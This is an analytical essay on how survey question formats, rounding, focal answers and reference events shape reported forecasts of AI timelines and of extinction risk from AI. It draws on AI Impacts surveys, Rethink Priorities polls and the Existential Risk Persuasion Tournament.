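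The executives Yale surveyed each picked one option instead of distributing probability, but a similar calculation applies. Suppose 63% had no view and picked at random, and everyone else chose "never". Two-thirds of the guessers would have picked one of the two dates, making 42% of the whole sample. With a single option for the next ten years, the figure would have been about 32%, and with the five options in the last row of the table, 25%. The real executives weren't guessing quite like that, because guessers would have split evenly between five years and ten, and four times as many executives chose ten. The calculation shows only how much of a headline figure the list of options could account for.

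### Two ways to ask about a date

Researchers can link probabilities to dates with two question formats. A *fixed-year* question gives a date and asks for the probability, for example "How likely is it by 2050?" A *fixed-probability* question gives a probability and asks for the date, for example "By what year is it 50% likely?"

A person with settled beliefs should give matching answers to the fixed-year and fixed-probability questions. We can draw those beliefs as a curve that starts near zero today and shows the chance that the event will have happened by each later year. To answer the fixed-year question, the person finds the year on the horizontal axis and reads the height of the curve. To answer the fixed-probability question, they find the height and read the year. Someone who gives a 50% chance by 2050 should also answer "2050" when asked for the year by which the chance reaches 50%.

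Most of the evidence that people don't do this comes from surveys about when AI will match human abilities. In an early survey from 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked several groups of specialists only for the years by which they would see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. Respondents chose a year up to 5000 or ticked a box marked "never". The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The means were later because a minority chose very distant years, and the mean for the 90% question was 2183. The means also couldn't include anyone who ticked "never".

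The research group AI Impacts has since run a series of surveys with both formats. It randomly gives half the respondents in each survey fixed-year questions and the other half fixed-probability questions, so any consistent difference in their answers is due to the format. The questions are about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a more demanding standard than Müller and Bostrom's.

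The first edition, in 2016, had 352 respondents, all of whom had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) call the two formats logically equivalent but report that respondents answered them differently. In their regression, which controls for seniority, region and other characteristics, the expected waiting time was about 29% shorter for people who were given fixed probabilities. The estimate is imprecise (p = 0.04), but the researchers saw an effect in every prediction question they asked and in their pilot studies.

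The fixed-year format again gave later dates in 2022, among 738 researchers, and in 2023, among 2,778. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023 the 50% point was 17 years away for respondents given fixed probabilities and 34 years away for those given fixed years. This 17-year difference is larger than the change reported as that edition's headline finding, that researchers' combined 50% date had moved 13 years earlier since 2022, from 2060 to 2047.

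Those figures come from curves that the researchers fitted to each person's answers and then averaged. The raw answers show the same gap. Adamczewski (2024) published their medians in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

| High-level machine intelligence, 2023 survey | Fixed-probability median | Fixed-year median |
|---|---|---|
| Time until a 10% chance | 5 years | 10 years |
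| Time until a 50% chance | 20 years | 40 years |
| Chance within 20 years | 50% | 30% |

The mean answers in the fixed-probability half are useless by comparison, presumably because a few respondents typed an enormous number to mean "never". For the 90% question, the median was 50 years and the mean was about 457,000 years.

Part of the gap probably arises because a question that asks when something will be 50% likely assumes that it will become 50% likely at some point. A respondent who doubts this has to refuse, invent a date, or enter a placeholder such as 9999. The fixed-year question lets the same person write 10%. But the years in a fixed-year question may also influence answers, as Schwarz's television categories did. If the researcher asks about 10, 20 and 40 years, respondents may infer that the event belongs near the end of that range and assign less probability to the earlier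 dates.

Changing the description of the event moved the dates even more than changing the format. Some respondents were asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, and others when machines would be able to do every *task*. Occupations are made of tasks, so the two dates should be about the same, but in 2023 the 50% date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Respondents asked about occupations had first considered four particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made the difficulties of automation more vivid. Adamczewski combined the two questions, used medians instead of means, and got 2073.

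Grace, Stewart and colleagues say they don't know which format is more accurate, and the organisers give the two equal weight. For AI capabilities, this can eventually be checked by seeing whether the milestones arrive. The newest published results are from 2023. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written after a journal accepted those results in 2025, lists a 2024 edition whose results had not yet been published.

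The pattern is less clear in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which asked AI researchers both kinds of question about when AI would have experiences of its own. With fixed dates, the median probability was 1% for 2024, 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. A straight line between the first two points reaches 10% at around the start of 2028. With fixed probabilities, the median year for a 10% chance was 2030, which is only slightly later, whereas in AI Impacts' surveys fixed probabilities gave earlier dates. The means differed much more. The mean probability for 2024 was already above 12%, but the mean year for a 10% chance was 2059. The public's median year for a 10% chance was also 2030, and its mean was 2108. The survey had no "never" option, which the paper suggests may have made the fixed-probability dates too early.

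For extinction, the choice of format is easier. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ever causing human extinction cannot name the year by which it is 50% likely, because there isn't one. If a pollster insists on an answer, the number won't reflect the respondent's opinion. The remaining option is to ask how likely extinction is by a fixed year, though respondents may not pay attention to which year it is.

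### Does a longer horizon raise the answer?

A coherent answer for a later horizon can't be lower than the answer for an earlier one. How much higher it should be depends on how the risk is spread over time. The simplest assumption is a constant yearly risk *h*, the chance that the disaster happens in any given year if it hasn't happened already. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *h*, and the chance of getting through *T* years is that number multiplied by itself *T* times. The probability of disaster within *T* years is therefore

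*p*(*T*) = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*.

If someone gives AI a 5% chance of causing extinction by 2100, 74 years from 2026, solving for *h* gives a yearly risk of about 0.07% and a ten-year risk of about 0.7%. Conversely, someone who gives a 5% chance for the next ten years and expects the yearly risk to stay the same should give about 32% by 2100.

Many people adjust far less than this. Psychologists call it *scope insensitivity* when people give nearly the same answer for very different time periods, or for disasters of very different sizes. Daniel Kahneman, who studied it for decades, expected to see it among the volunteers in Philip Tetlock's forecasting competition, which identified the superforecasters. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, describes how Barbara Mellers, one of the competition's leaders, tested this by asking forecasters how likely Bashar al-Assad's government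 in Syria was to fall. Ordinary forecasters gave a 40% chance for the next three months and 41% for the next six.

Those numbers don't break any rule of probability, since 41% is more than 40%, but they imply a very odd drop in risk. The government has a 60% chance of surviving the first three months, and only one percentage point is left for a collapse in the next three. If it survives the first three months, its chance of collapsing in the next three is therefore 1 in 60, or less than 2%, down from 40%.

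Superforecasters gave a probability of 15% for three months and 24% for six. If the risk is constant, 15% over three months implies about 28% over six, so their answers were not far off. Kahneman was surprised that they did so well. The ordinary forecasters were volunteers who practised on questions of this type and received scores. Members of the public who are asked about extinction in an online poll have had no such practice.

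Rethink Priorities ran one of the few polls on AI that asked about more than one time period. In its April 2023 survey, reported in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023), Americans rated how likely AI was to cause human extinction. The share choosing the lowest option, "not at all likely", fell from 66% for the next ten years to 46% for the next 50 years.

A worded scale can't show whether a fifth of people changing their answer is enough of a response to the longer period. Suppose everyone calls a probability "not at all likely" when it is below some threshold, say 1%, and believes the risk is constant over time. For small probabilities, the 50-year risk is then about five times the ten-year risk. The poll would mean that 46% of people put the ten-year risk below about 0.2%, 20% put it between 0.2% and 1%, and 34% put it higher, which is plausible. But the result is equally compatible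 with 20% of people responding strongly to the time period and the other 80% ignoring it.

Rounding may explain part of what looks like scope insensitivity in the public's percentages. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's survey, the public's median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%. If the yearly risk is constant from 2022, the year of the tournament, that implies about 0.7% by 2050 and 0.2% by 2030. Respondents need decimals to give those answers. Someone who assumes the same constant risk but uses whole numbers will write 1% for 2050 and either 0% or 1% for 2030. An answer of 1% for 2030 is five times the consistent figure, and it makes the probability appear to have only halved when the period shrank from 78 years to eight. This is one more reason to be wary of percentage questions about the near future.

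AI researchers are a little more sensitive to the time period than one might guess from their medians. In the 2023 survey, one group gave the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no time limit, and another group gave the probability of this happening "within the next 100 years". Both medians were 5%. AI Impacts treats the agreement as a sign that the answer is robust, but respondents may also have skipped over the last few words. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the results by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 47% of the first group and 41% of the second put the chance above 10%, so some people do seem to have noticed the time limit. Since 5% is a popular round number, two groups with somewhat different beliefs can easily share it as a median.

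### Why the risk from AI need not be constant

A constant risk is a sensible assumption for asteroids, which strike at about the same average rate every century, but it's much harder to defend for AI. Most accounts of how AI could cause extinction involve systems more capable than today's, so the yearly risk could be tiny until such systems exist, rise sharply afterwards, and then fall again if people learn to control them or decide not to build them. On that view, the probability of extinction by a given date depends mainly on whether the dangerous period begins before that date.

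Each row in the next table describes a person who puts the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at exactly 5%.

| When the risk falls, counting from 2026 | Within 10 years | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the whole period | 0.7% | 1.7% | 5% |
| Evenly, but only from 2045 | 0% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Evenly, but only in the next 15 years | 3.4% | 5% | 5% |

All three people give coherent answers. The third gives the same answer for 2050 and 2100, so anyone who tested for scope insensitivity by comparing those two answers would wrongly conclude that this person had ignored the date.

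Forecasts of extinction by a particular year therefore depend on question format, as forecasts of AI progress do. Suppose a researcher thinks that high-level machine intelligence has a 5% chance of causing extinction, and that any extinction would happen soon after it arrives. The risk within 20 years is then 5% of the chance that it arrives within 20 years. In the 2023 survey that chance was 50% or 30%, depending on the format of the question, so the extinction risk is 2.5% or 1.5%, even though the researcher's opinion about how dangerous the technology is stays the same.

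News can have the same effect. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' predicted dates for advanced AI moved 13 years earlier. That should have raised their probabilities of extinction by 2040, even if they thought AI no more dangerous than before, but it gave them no reason to change their probabilities with no time limit. Two polls with different horizons can therefore show different trends without any respondent being inconsistent.

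A pollster can distinguish people who expect an early danger from people who ignored the date by adding a question: if AI has not caused extinction by 2050, how likely is it to do so between 2050 and 2100? Someone who gave 5% for both 2050 and 2100 because they think the danger will be over by 2050 should answer close to zero. Someone who ignored the date will probably say 5% again.

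## Why do percentage answers about rare events come out high?

A question that fixes the date and asks for a percentage gives the pollster a probability for a definite event. On 2 and 3 June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the percentage likelihood that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. From 2,407 replies, Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, estimated that American adults would give a median answer of 15% and a mean of 26%. The most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would answer exactly zero.

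That median is about 40 times the 0.38% that superforecasters gave in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and more than seven times the 2% median from the tournament organisers' survey of the public, which also asked for a percentage. Part of the gap between the two public surveys may come from what respondents read while answering. Rethink Priorities' questionnaire included a statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 59% agreed with it. Respondents who agreed before reaching the extinction question might have felt awkward writing 0.1%.

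Nobody can check whether the 15% is right, but researchers have compared people's estimates with known rates for floods and causes of death. They have also found several reasons why people who think a probability is close to zero report a much higher one.

### Mean and median

Suppose 90% of a sample answer 0% and 10% answer 50%. The mean is 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 50% = 5%, and the median is 0%. A newspaper could report that the public sees a 5% chance of disaster, although nobody in the sample gave that answer. The median may be too low, because some respondents may have rounded a small probability down to 0%.

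When most people believe a probability is close to zero, a few mistaken answers can greatly raise the mean, because an answer can be far too high but only slightly too low. If 1,000 people all believe the chance is 1 in a million and one of them answers 100% as a joke, the mean rises to about 0.1%, a thousand times too high. If the 4% of voters who said they believed in reptilian rulers also answered 100% for every disaster, they would add four percentage points to every mean.

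A few extreme answers move the median much less than the mean. A small group of jokers could not have produced Rethink Priorities' median of 15%, since half the public gave that number or a higher one. If the median is wrong, the causes must affect a large part of the sample. Elsey and Moss warn that the mean may mislead, and recommend showing the whole distribution of answers. Small probabilities are often combined by averaging their orders of magnitude instead of the percentages, but that fails here because some people answered zero, which has no order of magnitude.

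### "Fifty-fifty"

In everyday English, "fifty-fifty" often means "who knows?" Several surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, found a suspicious spike of answers at 50%. In two studies, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, found that the spike appeared when people had to come up with a number themselves and vanished when they chose from a scale with the options written out. They concluded that some people who write 50 mean "who knows?" rather than a probability of 50%.

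An answer of 50 given in this way is a focal answer, a default that stands in for a considered estimate. *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability* (Bruine de Bruin et al., 2000) examined who gives this answer, and when, in a large sample of adolescents and adults. Children, less educated adults and people less comfortable with numbers said 50 more often. People also said it more often about events they felt less control over. They said it less often when asked what percentage of a population would suffer some harm than when asked how likely the harm was to happen to one person.

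Both findings about questions are a problem for surveys on extinction. Ordinary people have less control over extinction than over almost any other event, and surveys can't use the population wording because extinction happens to everybody or to nobody.

Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, tested whether people say 50 to mean "who knows?" They asked 1,020 people for the chance that they would live or die in the next ten years, and then whether the number was a good estimate or they did not know the chances. People said they did not know more often after answering 50 than after giving other numbers. Whatever the number, the "don't know" answers were also less closely related to age, illness and visits to specialists, which ought to affect a person's chance of survival. Discarding the 50s would therefore still leave some answers that mean "don't know". For extinction,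 researchers have no measure like age or illness to check which answers carry information.

The largest body of evidence on how people use percentage scales comes from the Health and Retirement Study, which has interviewed older Americans every two years since 1992. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) covers seven rounds of interviews, from 2002 to 2014. The table shows some of the questions. Its last column counts only answers from 1 to 24 or from 76 to 99 that are not multiples of 5, such as 2 or 97.

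| Event | Answered 50 | Answered 0 or 100 | Precise answers near the ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stock market rises within a year | 33.5% | 9.0% | 1.6% |
| The US has an economic depression within ten years | 23.4% | 14.8% | 1.1% |
| The respondent loses their job within a year | 12.9% | 40.5% | 3.1% |
| The respondent's own medical costs exceed $8,000 next year | 7.9% | 26.0% | 7.1% |

People answered 50 more often when asked about the national economy than about their own jobs and bills. A question about extinction is more like the questions about the national economy, and the depression question is the closest on the list to a national catastrophe. Some of the people who answered 50 to the depression question no doubt meant 50%.

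If 23.4% of Rethink Priorities' respondents had also answered 50, and all of them had meant "no idea", they would have contributed 11.7 points of the 26-point mean. Without them, the mean would be about 19%. The median would also fall, though the published figures don't show by how much. Even on this generous assumption, focal answers account for only part of the result.

Deleting all the 50s is crude, since some are sincere. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, looked at how to redistribute the excess 50s over the rest of the scale instead. In the example where 90% of answers are 0 and the rest are 50, spreading the 50s in proportion to the other answers would move them all to 0, and the mean would fall from 5% to 0. This improves the estimate only if people who answer 50 to mean "no idea" hold roughly the same beliefs as everyone else.

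### Rounding

Few people use the whole scale from 0 to 100. Most of the older Americans in the Health and Retirement Study gave multiples of 5 or 10. Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari, who examined the 2006 interviews in work published in 2010, suggested that people may round to keep the conversation simple or to signal that they have only a rough idea.

In the pooled data, about half of the respondents gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle, and only about 5% did the opposite. This helps in studying rare events, because someone who rounds 43 to 40 may still distinguish 2 from 5. People with more education and better scores on cognitive tests rounded less across the whole scale. But the scale was designed to capture answers no finer than whole percentages.

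Rounding a small belief can change it in either direction. A person who believes the chance is 1 in 1,000 and rounds to the nearest whole percent writes 0. Another person with the same belief may write 1 because 0 seems to mean "impossible", and so report ten times what they believe. Rounding up to 1 changes the mean much more than rounding down to 0. Suppose everyone in a sample believes the chance is 1 in 10,000, and 80% write 0 while 20% write 1. The mean is 0.2%, which is 20 times too high. It would be correct only if exactly one person in a hundred wrote 1.

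Some respondents who answered 1% in Rethink Priorities' poll probably meant "very small, but not zero" and were thinking in whole numbers, so they had no lower answer to choose. The 1% answers may therefore reflect beliefs that differ by several orders of magnitude.

Giustinelli and colleagues account for rounding by replacing each answer with a range. They use a person's other answers to infer how coarsely that person rounds, separately for the middle of the scale and the ends. For example, someone who answered 5, 85, 30 and 60 to four questions about personal finances appears to round to the nearest 5 near the ends and to the nearest 10 in the middle. If that person answers 5 to another question, their belief lies between 2.5% and 7.5%. If they answer 0, it lies between 0 and 2.5%, a range that includes 1 in 40 and 1 in a billion. The ranges show how imprecise the answers are, but the method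 needs many answers per person, and polls about extinction seldom ask more than a few questions.

### Random error next to zero

Mistakes in reporting a belief also raise the average answer when the belief is near zero, even if the mistakes are equally likely to go up or down, because answers can't go below 0%. Suppose a group of people all believe the chance is 1%, and each misses by 5 points, half of them upwards and half downwards. The first half answer 6%. The others would answer −4%, but the lowest they can write is 0. The average answer is 3%, three times what they all believe.

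Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, worked out a precise version of this idea. They assume that people estimate a probability by searching their memory, counting the episodes in which the event happened and dividing by the total. Each time they check an episode, there is a small chance *d* that they misread it, taking a "yes" for a "no" or the reverse. If the true proportion is *P*, people correctly count a share (1 − *d*) of the true cases and wrongly count a share *d* of the rest. Their average estimate is therefore

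*P*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *P*)*d* = *P* + *d* − 2*dP*.

When *P* is 50%, the errors cancel and the average estimate is right. When *P* is zero, every error is a false "yes", so the average is *d*. The next table shows the average estimate when *d* is 5%, meaning that people misread one episode in 20.

| True probability | Average estimate | Ratio of estimate to truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 5.0001% | 50,000 |
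| 1 in 1,000 | 5.09% | 51 |
| 1% | 5.9% | 5.9 |
| 10% | 14% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 86% | 0.96 |

For the first two rows, the average depends almost entirely on *d*. A pollster who got 5.0% for one disaster and 5.1% for another would have no practical way to tell that one was a thousand times more likely than the other.

Taking the median only sometimes removes this error. Suppose the event never happens, *d* is 5%, and people search only ten episodes. About 60% of them will misread none and answer 0, so the median is 0 while the mean is 5%. If they search a hundred episodes, fewer than 1% will misread none, and the median will also be about 5%.

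Costello and Watts credit earlier work, including a 1994 paper by Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu, with a similar explanation of how noise makes people avoid the extremes. They added the prediction that certain errors would cancel. For any two events A and B, probability theory requires that P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0. If their model is right, each of the four estimates should be biased, but the biases should add up to zero. In two experiments, people's estimates combined in this way averaged very close to zero.

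Nobody has a memory of past extinctions to search, but Costello and Watts say that their argument applies to noise from any source, not just misremembering. The formula is therefore a reasonable first guess for extinction questions, though *d* could be quite different for them than for everyday events.

### A pull towards the middle

People who are unsure of an answer may also lean towards a middling one deliberately, or at least consistently. In work published in 2023, the economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber asked people to solve problems and say how sure they were of their solutions. The less sure people were, the closer their answers lay to a value in the middle. This held for choices between gambles and for economic forecasts. People asked about human extinction have good reason to be unsure, so their answers may lean towards the middle too.

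The formula for partition dependence fits such a pull if the list has two options, "it happens" and "it doesn't". The answer is then a weighted average, with weight *w* on 50% and the rest on the person's belief. When *w* = 2*d*, this is the same as Costello and Watts's formula, so a person who misreads one episode in 20 gives, on average, the same answer as a person who puts a 10% weight on 50%.

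The cancelling test therefore can't distinguish noise from a pull to the middle, because both predict a sum of zero. Asking people twice might separate them, since noise should make the answers vary, while a steady pull should produce the same inflated answer both times.

People's estimates of their own survival show the overall pattern clearly, because researchers can estimate each person's real chances from death records and personal details. Grevenbrock (2020), in *Cognition, Optimism and the Formation of Age-Dependent Survival Beliefs*, made these estimates for participants in the Health and Retirement Study. Among people of the same age, those with poor chances of reaching a given age overestimated them, and those with good chances underestimated them.

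Some evidence doesn't fit the noise formula. *Touching beliefs*, a study of touchscreen questionnaires, included test questions with known answers. Every respondent gave a 0% chance of a river drying up, which the researchers had chosen as an impossible event, whereas the formula predicts an average above zero. When the chance of drawing a particular ball was 2 in 5, the average answer was 34.5%, whereas the formula predicts slightly above 40%. People can evidently use zero without error when they know that something can't happen. Extinction from AI is different, because most people can't rule it out from what they know.

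*Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019) describes a survey in which people used a slider from 0% to 100% to show what various phrases meant to them. Universiteit Leiden (2021) reports that people still gave words like "impossible" and "never" a 10% chance. One of the researchers wondered whether they were thinking "never say never". Because the slider stops at 0%, errors by people who meant zero could only raise their answers, which would produce the same result.

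### How much of the 26% could be error?

Under the noise formula, if people's answers have a mean of 26%, their mean belief is (26% − *d*) ÷ (1 − 2*d*). The formula is linear, so this holds even when people's beliefs differ, as long as everyone has the same *d*.

| Error rate *d* | Average belief behind a mean of 26% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 26% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 25% | 2% |

The average belief comes out small only if the error rate, *d*, is very large. With *d* at 25%, people would answer 25% on average for something impossible and 75% for something certain. The Dutch figure of 10% for "impossible" suggests a lower *d*, which would still leave the average belief at 20%. If we first remove about a quarter of the sample as empty 50s, as in the earlier calculation, and then correct for a *d* of 10%, the mean falls from 26% to about 11%.

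These corrections are rough, and *d* may be much higher for a subject that people know nothing about. Still, it is hard to get from 26% to the superforecasters' 0.38% by removing noise and focal answers alone. Either many Americans thought extinction from AI was a serious possibility, or the number they typed had little to do with any belief about probability. Two findings give the second explanation some support. In the same poll, 68% said that they worried at most a little in daily life about the negative effects of AI, and the median of the tournament organisers' public sample fell a long way when people answered in odds.

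### When pollsters group the answers

Percentage answers can also lose information when pollsters group them into bands. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025, asking them to rate the likelihood of certain outcomes from 0 to 100. Its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) groups the answers into five bands: 0–20, 21–40, 41–60, 61–80 and 81–100. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) counts 61 and above as "likely", and reports that two-thirds of adults gave an answer in that range for the chance of "significant harm to humanity" if developers build advanced AI without proper safeguards.

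The bands are only a limited problem for that question, because most people answered near the top and the harm could be well short of extinction. They would be useless for a question about extinction itself, because the lowest band includes both 1 in 5 and 1 in a million, which differ by a factor of 200,000. At least half of the answers in Rethink Priorities' poll would fall into that band, including every answer of 0 or 1.

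Bands can also inflate the average. An analyst who has only the five shares will often assume that everyone's answer is at the midpoint of their band. If the whole sample believed the chance was 1 in a million, every answer would fall in the lowest band, and the analyst would calculate a mean of 10%.

Later surveys that ask for numbers are hard to compare with Rethink Priorities' 15%. The Future of Life Institute's question was conditional and concerned a milder outcome, and the people surveyed at the Harvard event had chosen to attend a talk about extinction.

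### Deaths and floods

If these explanations are right, people should overestimate rare events that we can count. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), by Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, is the classic test. They told people how many Americans died each year from one cause, such as motor vehicle accidents, and asked them to estimate the number for dozens of other causes. People overestimated rare causes such as botulism and tornadoes, and underestimated common ones such as heart disease and diabetes.

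As in the noise table, the estimates were too high for rare causes of death and too low for common ones. People were estimating numbers of deaths, so the pattern does not depend on a percentage scale. But the causes that people overestimate also tend to be dramatic ones that get into the newspapers. Drama and news coverage would raise the answers for AI and nuclear war too, even without random error.

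In a more recent study, *Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta* (2020), Mol, Botzen and colleagues surveyed 1,848 homeowners in 2018 who lived behind river dikes. The law required dikes that would fail no more than about once in 1,250 years (a yearly chance of 0.08%) for 87% of them, and once in 2,000 years for the rest. The researchers asked how often a flood would reach the respondent's house. People answered on a logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies the number of years, or ticked a separate box for "never".

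Most homeowners overestimated the probability, even when the researchers counted any answer within 75% of the legal standard as correct. About 10% expected a flood at least once every ten years, which is at least 125 times the legal standard for most of the sample. A legal standard is not a measured frequency, and some dikes may fall short of theirs. But once in ten years is still hard to defend, because the most recent severe river floods in the Netherlands had been in 1993 and 1995, and no dikes had given way in either.

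On a logarithmic scale, errors can go down as easily as up, because someone who thinks "once in 1,000 years" can mistakenly answer "once in 10,000 years" as easily as "once in 100 years". Answers are also not rounded to whole percentages. People still overestimated on this scale, so the scale from 0 to 100 cannot be the whole cause of high answers. Better questions should reduce the error without removing it.

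The same homeowners had also described the probability in words, and the two sets of answers are inconsistent. Fewer than 5% called the chance of a flood high or very high, so at least half of those who expected one every ten years or sooner did not consider that a high probability. Nearly 15% chose zero on the worded scale, but 28% ticked "never" when asked for a number of years. At least some of these people had no settled belief for the question to measure.

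The respondents' answers still followed some patterns. People whose homes would be under deeper water in a flood gave higher probabilities. People who worried about floods also gave higher probabilities and were more likely to overestimate, although worry could be a result of the estimate as well as a cause. People in areas with stricter dike standards gave much the same answers as the others, perhaps because anyone can see that their land is low but few know the legal standard for their dike.

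### When people underestimate

The 28% who said a flood would never reach their house underestimated the risk, since the researchers had sampled only areas at risk. Very few answers fell between theirs and those of the people who expected a flood within a century, so a mean would describe neither group. If we convert the answers to yearly probabilities, the 10% who said ten years or less add at least one percentage point to the mean. Even if everybody else had said "never", the mean would be more than 12 times the standard for most of the sample. Rethink Priorities' poll has a similar split on a smaller scale, with 13% at zero and a long tail of very high answers.

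A person can overestimate the probability of a flood and still underestimate the damage. Most of the Dutch homeowners underestimated how deep the water would be in their homes, and up to about a third underestimated the cost. Someone deciding whether to move the electrics upstairs needs both numbers, and overestimating one doesn't reliably make up for underestimating the other.

People also underestimate events that are likely. Grevenbrock found that participants aged 70 and younger, who mostly have good chances of living another decade or so, were too pessimistic on average, while those aged 75 and older were too optimistic. If a poll asked how likely an AI system is to cause a fatal accident by 2100, which is close to certain, the mean answer would probably be too low.

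Memory also affects the answers. Homeowners who recalled unusually high water near their homes were less likely than others to underestimate the chance of a flood. Nobody has such a memory of extinction, which may help explain why people tend to ignore it until a question brings it up.

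## How much do odds, frequencies and reference events change the answer?

If the percentage scale pushes answers about rare events upwards, another format might bring them down. Researchers have tried odds, counts out of 100 or 100,000, scales with extra room for tiny values, and lists of reference events. Most of these formats change the answer by a modest factor. The exception is a test in the public survey attached to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where the median fell by a factor of more than half a million.

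### The tournament's second survey

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. To compare with the experts and superforecasters, the organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The graduates' median probability was 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100, and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both numbers fell between the superforecasters' medians and the experts'. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karger recalls wondering at first whether the organisers had learned anything by asking the specialists.

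The organisers then questioned the same people again, this time showing them ten reference events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each disaster.

| Extinction by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median in odds, after reference events | Factor |
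|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Some online discussions quote 1 in 30 million as the chance of extinction from any cause, but that is the figure for AI alone.

The two answers for AI imply 160 million and about 270 expected deaths. A government would treat AI as an emergency if it took the first number literally, but as a smaller risk than lightning if it took the second.

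The median estimate for AI was two-fifths of the median for all causes when respondents answered in percentages, and half when they answered in odds. Respondents seem to have kept a rough idea of AI's share of the risk, even though their estimates of the total risk were much lower in odds. The medians don't show how many individuals were consistent in this way.

### Why did the answers fall so far?

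One explanation is that people mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, as in election forecasts, and see odds used for rare events such as winning the lottery. Someone who thinks extinction is conceivable but extremely unlikely may therefore answer "2%" when asked for a percentage and "1 in a million" when asked for odds, without having changed their mind.

The same public sample gave a median of 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, for AI-caused extinction by 2030, so people are able to write small percentages. Still, 2% may have felt small for an event as distant as 2100.

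The reference events may also have pulled the answers down. As with Schwarz's television categories, respondents may treat a list as a hint about what the researcher considers normal, and a researcher who mentions lightning and newborn presidents seems to expect a tiny number. The organisers later reran the survey without the rarest events on the list. Karger says that several people just chose the lowest number on the list. These people would answer 1 in 10 million if the list stopped there, but 1 in 300,000, which is 33 times higher, if it stopped at lightning.

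Karger suggests that these people may be badly miscalibrated, or may only be trying to say that the risk is very low. Copying can't explain all the answers, though. Both medians are below 1 in 10 million, so at least half of the respondents gave a probability lower than a newborn's chance of becoming president.

A more favourable explanation is that people already believed the probabilities were tiny, and odds gave them a practical way to write that down. As a percentage, 1 in 30 million is 0.0000033%, which is awkward to write and easy to misread. On this view, the reference events taught people how to use the scale, and the second set of answers is better.

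However, the second set looks too low, at least for extinction from any cause. The tournament's experts and superforecasters put the chance of extinction from natural causes alone at about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000, which is 600 times the public's odds answer of 1 in 15 million for all causes. That estimate is also a judgement, but we can make a cruder one from geology. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs has happened once in the past 66 million years. At that rate, the chance of another between 2022 and 2100 is about 1 in 850,000. To believe the public's figure, a respondent would need to think that humanity had a better than 94% chance of surviving such an impact, and that nuclear war, pandemics, AI and everything else added no risk.

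The order of the surveys could also have affected the answers. Everyone had already answered in percentages when the organisers asked the same question again, this time with a short lesson about small probabilities. Some respondents may have concluded that their first answers were wrong and looked for much lower ones.

### An experiment with four groups

The organisers changed both the format and the presence of reference events between the surveys, so the results can't show how much each contributed. A researcher could separate the effects by assigning people at random to four groups: percentages alone, percentages with reference events, odds alone, and odds with reference events. The second group would see the reference events as percentages too, such as a 0.0003% chance of dying from lightning. Each person would answer only once, so the order of the questions couldn't affect the results.

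The tournament's survey covers only the first and last of these conditions. Each row below shows a pattern that would have produced the survey's two medians for AI.

| What causes the drop | Percentages alone | Percentages with events | Odds alone | Odds with events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds format only | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 30 million |
| Reference events only | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million |
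| Both, equally | 1 in 50 | 1 in 39,000 | 1 in 39,000 | 1 in 30 million |
| Only the combination | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million |

The third row assumes that the effects multiply. The total drop is about 5.8 orders of magnitude, and each change accounts for 2.9 of them.

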